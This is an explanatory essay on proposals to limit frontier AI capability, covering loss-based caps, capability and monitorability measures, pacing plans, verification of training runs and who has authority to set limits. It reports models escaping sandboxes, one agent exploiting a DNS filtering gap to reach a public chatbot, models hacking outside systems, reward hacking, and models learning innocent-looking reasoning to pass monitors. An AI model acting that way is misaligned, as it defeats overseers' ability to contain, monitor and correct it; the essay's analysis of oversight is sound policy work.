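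Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chart calls log-perplexity. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens at three successive steps. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely options.

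Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, confirms that OpenAI's numbers use the natural logarithm. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. (With logarithms to base 2, it would be 2.0.)

Pachocki treats this as a measure of intelligence because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in a shorter file by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 cuts the file from about 1.43 bits per token to about 1.10, making it 23% shorter. For the file to get any shorter, the model has to find more of the patterns in the text. Pachocki thinks the techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this.

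### The trend and the abilities that came with it

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese article on the essay, gives the levels that Pachocki linked to new abilities:

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
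| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Possibly another sudden change |

Going from 2.7 options to 2.1 makes a large difference over a whole program because it applies to every token. For a typical program of 1,000 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

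The loss has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki expects that research on AI could accelerate like an avalanche around 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

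This forecast assumes that abilities will keep appearing as the loss falls. There is some evidence that the two are linked. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level. But all the models had the same training text, tokenization and basic design. The researchers also found these levels by testing the models, not by calculating them in advance, and the same is true of Pachocki's list. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So a company that promises to stop at 0.70 doesn't know which abilities it is giving up.

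The curve itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI, suspects the sudden change in slope is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower total loss, 240 against 250, so it predicts the page better.

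### The floor under the loss

Some text is unpredictable for any mind. If a page lists the results of fair coin tosses, the best possible loss is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, per toss. Ordinary text and code also contain choices that nothing before them determines, such as the name a programmer gives to a file.

Researchers include this floor in scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data. A common version is

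L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E at 1.69 for their mixture of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, their formula gives

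1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Making the model and its data ten times larger would take a hundred times as much compute and lower the loss only to about 1.81. (OpenAI's models can have a loss of 0.76 because code is more predictable and the tokens are different, not because they have broken through the floor.)

E is a natural limit on prediction, but reaching it would not mean a model had maximum intelligence. A model that perfectly predicted the moves in amateur chess games would also predict the amateurs' mistakes. Its prediction error on those games could go no lower, yet a program that had learned to win would still beat every amateur who played them.

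The average also hides rare but difficult steps. Suppose one token in a million requires a real discovery, and a new model raises the probability of these tokens from one in a thousand to near certainty. The average loss falls by only about 0.000007. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to study a related problem, and they note that average losses follow clean trends but hide large differences between kinds of text.

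No one can measure E directly, either. Researchers estimate it by extending a curve beyond the models they have trained, so the estimate may include regularities that those models were too weak to learn. For example, if a text gives the product of two huge primes and then the primes themselves, the product determines the primes, but a model that can't factor it has to guess them.

It is hard to judge how large a step Pachocki's next level is without knowing the floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were 0.20.

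### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published the loss curve for Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he saw several problems with using it as a limit.

The companies' numbers are not comparable because each company uses its own test data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. An independent group could partly solve this by running every model on the same new text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But companies would have to let outsiders test their raw pretrained models, which they usually keep private.

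Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement in AI. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

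OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on its index accelerated around the time companies began to rely on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have restricted very little of this progress.

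Companies could also raise the measured loss without making a model weaker, according to the summary of Kaplan's argument in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). For example, a developer could make a model give half its probability to a nonsense token that never appears. Every real token would then get half its former probability, which adds 0.69 to the loss. When people used the model, a program could ignore the nonsense token. An inspector would notice this, but might not notice a small change in the training data that made the model worse at predicting the test text but nothing else.

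Finally, a cap on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. A model that learns by earning rewards can learn to exploit a badly designed task instead of doing it properly. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time spent below a cap to find better training methods.

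Pachocki had already proposed basing limits on loss together with other measurements, so the disagreement is mostly about how much those limits should depend on loss. It would help to know how much a cap on loss would slow AI down.

### How fast AI improves at the same perplexity

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He calculated the perplexity of the raw pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using text newer than anything the models had trained on. He then fitted a formula to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date.

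At fixed perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks a cap might still be worthwhile, and that this might even be the right amount of slowing.

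Ivanov got nearly the same estimate with code, web pages and other kinds of text. This answers one of Ord's criticisms, that newer models may do well on OpenAI's test because developers now train them on more code.

The 52% figure might not hold under an actual cap. In Ivanov's data, developers were free to improve pretraining and everything else at the same time. Under a cap, they would move their best people and most of their chips to the parts that were still unrestricted, so capability at fixed perplexity would probably rise faster. Ivanov doesn't know how likely the result is to carry over to a cap.

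### Testing capability directly

The alternative is to limit what a finished model can do. Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score, using a method that schools also use to compare pupils who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and tests on the same scale. A model's expected result on a test depends on how far its ability is above or below the test's difficulty, much as a chess player's expected score depends on the gap in Elo ratings. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests, as long as results from enough other models connect the tests they took.

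Such an index counts gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1-mini 136.6 points in September 2024, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. The index is also less affected than a single test when scores reach the maximum. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 later scored 90.2%. A law that set its limit at 95% on MMLU would never apply to anyone. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, an honest score can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

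But scores on an index depend on which tests go into it. Anthropic's version, which Kaplan used, includes many private tests, and *Epoch AI*, a short guide to the organisation's work, warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. o3 scores 147 on the public index and 149 on Anthropic's. That difference doesn't matter much in a research paper, but if the legal limit were 148, o3 would be under it on the public index and over it on Anthropic's.

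Kaplan's objection about gaming also applies to capability tests, perhaps more strongly. A developer can lower a score just by giving the model less time or fewer tools. A developer can also learn from the loss during training that a model is about to become too capable, whereas a test of a finished model can only show this afterwards. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has argued that capability evaluations are not on track for the role that governments and companies expect them to play. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and such commitments only work if someone can tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

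### Whether people can still monitor the model

A limit could instead depend on how well people can oversee a system. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, either a person or another AI model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. To measure how well this works, testers can give a model a reason to cheat or sabotage a task and record how often the monitor catches it. If two models misbehave equally often, a monitor that catches 99% of attempts by the first and 90% by its successor misses ten times as many of the successor's attempts.

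Measuring how well people can monitor a system comes closer to what they are worried about. An extremely capable system that people can reliably monitor may be safer than a weaker one that hides what it is doing. This measure also fits Pachocki's proposal, under which companies would not cross the next limit on loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain level. That ability isn't improving steadily. 虎嗅网 reports that parts of the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra were harder to monitor than before.

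Monitoring tests cover only the misbehaviour that testers know how to provoke. A legal requirement to pass them could also make them less reliable. If a developer trains a model until it passes, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning instead of learning to behave well.

Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. There are some early measurements related to this speedup. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A limit on the speedup could target recursive self-improvement directly, whatever a model's perplexity. But it is much easier for a company to measure how often its agents finish their tasks than how much sooner its next model arrives as a result.

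### No unit for "smarter than people"

Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but none of these measures is a useful way to compare the two. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about a hundred times the computing that Forethought attributes to a person's learning, but that doesn't make the model a hundred times smarter than a person.

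Perplexity can be used to compare models with people, but the comparison is misleading. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token. AI was therefore superhuman by this measure years before it could do most office work, so a model's lead over people at prediction is a poor guide to its lead at anything else.

Epoch AI's index has no human reference point either. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. People could take the same tests and be placed on the scale, but nobody is an expert in every subject. Someone would have to decide whether to compare AI with one person, a team or the best specialist in each field. The measured gap between AI and people would also depend on how long the people had and which tests were included.

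Chess skill can be measured in Elo because people and machines can play the same game, and an Elo gap predicts how often each will win. But at a gap of 750 points the person almost never scores, so a hundred games would barely distinguish that gap from a much larger one. In research, there may be no human result to compare with. No person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof shows that AI was ahead on that problem, but not by how much.

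## How the proposed limits would work

Besides choosing a number, someone has to decide what the limit forbids, check that developers obey it and punish those who don't. The proposals for limiting AI differ most on these points, and on what would have to happen before anyone could raise or lift the limit.

### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published the shortest proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

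The statement is only about 30 words long, so it doesn't cover who would judge the consensus or what would happen to a company that ignored the ban. It also has no practical test for when the ban applies. A developer may find out that a model is a superintelligence only after training it, so a law meant to stop development earlier has to forbid something that people can recognise in advance, such as a training run above a certain size.

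*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes such a law. The law would block AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, but allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or has it only to a limited degree. Developers would have to count and report the computing power they use, and stay under caps on the amount used to train and run a system. Chipmakers could build the caps into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems only after people had learned how to build and govern them safely, and thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision.

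Aguirre would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools instead. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, and the caps would have to prevent those.

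In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft of an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties, and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves about 40% of that in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

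Better algorithms would weaken this cap, as they would any other, so MIRI's researchers also propose banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because an idea for a better algorithm is easier to hide than a training run that fills a building. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

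Countries that continued dangerous work could first face trade restrictions and, as a last resort, sabotage or armed force against their chips. The agreement would last until AI development could proceed without risking catastrophe. Its drafters thought it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but accepted that the political will didn't exist.

### A ceiling that rises

Altman and Brockman would let the limit rise in stages. Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in a commentary on their essay by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In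 a statement quoted by Landymore, Altman said the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow.

Suppose the rule for the first threshold is that monitors must catch at least 98% of a model's attempts to misbehave. A company whose monitors catch 99% may train a stronger model. If they catch only 90% of the new model's attempts, the company has to stop there until it improves its monitoring. This approach doesn't require a decision in advance about how capable AI may eventually become. Someone still has to decide what happens to the new model, which already exists and may be in use inside the company.

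Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This goes too far as a criticism of the principle. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had compared shared standards for AI companies to building codes and fire standards. A building code can allow taller towers as engineering improves and still prohibit unsafe ones today. But a building code sets numerical limits, inspectors check that builders follow them, and builders who don't can be forced to stop. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes is right in practice until someone settles these questions.

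### Pacing

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development that AI itself carries out. The letter included no rule for when to use these tools. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, one of the researchers who estimated how quickly AI software might improve itself. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not unless people can turn it off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

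Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put forward the most detailed pacing plan. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what a law should contain. Amodei still considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely.

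Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises the five parts of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models and could block both training and release.
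- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same sort of access as employees, as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

A company that met these requirements could still be sued. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself.

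The waiting period is the newest part. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, because each new model would have to wait 90 days before it could help build its successor. This would prevent an explosion in which software doubles in efficiency every few hours, but it would not limit how much AI improves in each round.

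METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). At today's speeds, removing all of that help would roughly halve the rate of improvement. The waiting period would slow progress less, because researchers would lose only the newest model for a few months and could keep using the previous one.

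A company could also try to avoid the wait by training a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Separating safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic's version of the rule still lets the new model do safety and security work, but a better tool for finding errors in training code would help with both safety and capability.

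Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 rounds a year. It has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 84 days. Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei offers to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

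Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei doesn't accept that stopping is the only safe option, and Anthropic hasn't adopted the longer wait, having no guarantee that its competitors will do the same. According to Parekh, Amodei said that even six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

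### The case against a ceiling

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. Karpf (2026) was also suspicious, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. But Karpf concluded that people outside the industry should regulate it, while Sacks used the charge to argue against the regulation itself.

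The charge of self-interest fits outside testing and embedded evaluators better than it fits the waiting period, because established companies can afford them more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. The waiting period would probably hurt the company with the best model most, since it couldn't use that model for research and its competitors would have time to catch up. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, the wait would be an odd way to protect Anthropic's lead.

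In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose controlling AI by limiting who can build powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads, and that a society relying on them is fragile because one model outside the system could do a lot of damage. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening its defences, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Regulators would deal with harmful uses as they arise, without setting a maximum capability.

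There is already some evidence that AI can strengthen defences. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Parekh notes that the company's models found many of them. In its 2025 essay, OpenAI called for a "resilience ecosystem" modelled on the companies, standards and emergency teams that protect computer networks.

These defences take time to build, so whether they are ready when needed depends on how fast AI becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. In its essay, OpenAI described this view alongside one in which superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, and warned that ordinary regulation might achieve little in the second case. A temporary ceiling would give a country more time to build resilience.

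### Why developers race even if they would rather not

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for A and then for B, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each get 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 3 for racing while the other holds back, and 0 for holding back alone. Both would rather hold back together than race each other, but holding back alone is the worst result. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. Two developers who both want to slow down will therefore race if each is only 60% sure the other will hold back.

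Now suppose that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability q, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. Both then get 2. Holding back is now A's better choice if

p > 2(1 − q)/(3 − q).

| Chance of catching a secret racer | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |

Verification can therefore replace most of the trust. It matters even more if a developer expects to win everything by racing alone, making that outcome worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does, so trust doesn't help. But with a 90% chance of getting caught, racing against a developer who holds back is worth only 2.3 on average, while also holding back is worth 4. A large enough fine would have a similar effect.

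The more developers there are, the less likely they are all to hold back. If five others each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing development and said that the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, Scientific American reported. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that even Anthropic was serious and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

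Amodei hopes competition can also encourage caution. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In the first table, this would make holding back alone worth more than 0. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

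### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI held back twice in 2026 without any agreement to rely on. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed computer environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason, early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability under the company's own safety rules.

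In early September, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought a pause might be hard to agree on. On 20 September another agent got out. It was supposed to look up information but had failed to reach a search engine directly, so it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

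Five days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, testing them, and running them with tools. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said it would abandon the training run in question and start a new one with more safety measures. OpenAI had already penalised the model for this kind of escape during the old run, but the penalty hadn't been enough. The company also said it might pause again in future.

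The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without a guarantee from its rivals. But OpenAI decided what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume, and nobody could have punished it for carrying on in secret. BFM.ru's Russian report *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* reported that experts doubted OpenAI was prepared to give its competitors time and suspected that the announcement was partly public relations.

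Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, but the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than that suggests, because any chips it freed could have served paying customers. Siddiqui reported that two weeks before the pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. ChatGPT kept running throughout, so someone watching OpenAI's data centres from outside would have had trouble telling whether training had stopped.

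### What inspectors can check

How hard a training run is to hide depends mostly on its size. The table shows roughly how many H100s a developer would need to finish a run in 90 days if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, and how much power they and their cooling would draw.

| Training run | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's cap) | 320 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
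| 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre's cap) | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines of a 450-megawatt data centre, and a power company would notice the demand. Half a megawatt is closer to what a large supermarket uses, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's cap would have to track the chips themselves.

Tracking advanced AI chips is possible in principle because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's supply, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and later check roughly where it is by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Chips already sold or smuggled would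 be much harder to find.

Counting chips isn't enough, though. Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing down AI. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could count the missiles and watch them being destroyed, but a chip running a forbidden training job looks exactly like one answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because most of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

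In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would hand over records of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of those runs to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a secret run left traces on 1% of a company's chips, examining 300 at random would find at least one chip with traces about 95% of the time. No law yet requires chips that can save these fingerprints, and the method would not cover chips that inspectors don't know about.

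Fingerprints can show how large a training run was, but not whether a company is obeying Amodei's waiting period, because the same model on the same chips might be fixing a security flaw or designing its successor. To tell the difference, someone has to read what employees ask it to do, which requires access inside the company. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. If OpenAI had given outside evaluators similar access before its September pause, its rivals would have had much better evidence that the training had stopped.

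## Who has the authority to set a limit

OpenAI could pause its training in September 2026 because it controlled the chips and employed the people who ran them. That control did not settle whether it had the right to make the decision for everyone else, which political philosophers call a question of legitimacy. A driver can block a road with a lorry without having the council's right to close it.

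A limit on AI needs both power and legitimacy behind it, because developers can ignore a limit that no one can enforce, and they will obey one they consider illegitimate only while someone is watching. People will also disagree about where the limit should be, and those who think it is in the wrong place need a reason to accept it anyway, as the losers of a fair election accept the result.

### Companies

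Companies still make most decisions about how capable AI becomes. Their claim to this authority is based partly on ownership, since they paid for the data centres and people may generally do what they like with their own property. They also know their models best.

On 29 September 2026 the US government endorsed this arrangement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

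1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

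The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord also sets no limit on capability. A company could follow all four layers and still build a system as powerful as it liked, and the committee at the top would belong to the company itself.

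The main objection to leaving the decision with companies is that they collect the profits while other people share the risks. Basu notes that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can weigh the potential profit against those risks before they buy. People who own no shares face the same risks without having agreed to them, which is also why landowners aren't entitled to store explosives next to a school.

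The companies' record doesn't help their case either. Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026).

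Even a company that asks for regulation has an interest in what the law contains. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than one already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies know things that nobody else knows, but that is a better reason to require them to testify than to let them set the limit.

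### National governments

A government can force companies to obey, and an elected one can claim that voters authorised it to. The US government has used this power mostly by executive order. An order Trump signed in June told agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

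*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The third layer of the voluntary accord therefore now has a government deadline, although Congress has never voted on it.

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

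| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

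The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting a limit, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, those measures would first apply to models several generations ahead of today's. Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But Congress would then have decided who may refuse a model and on what grounds, and a later president couldn't drop the requirement without going back to Congress.

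None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules when they introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Under the revised version, California could still set a stricter limit than the federal government.

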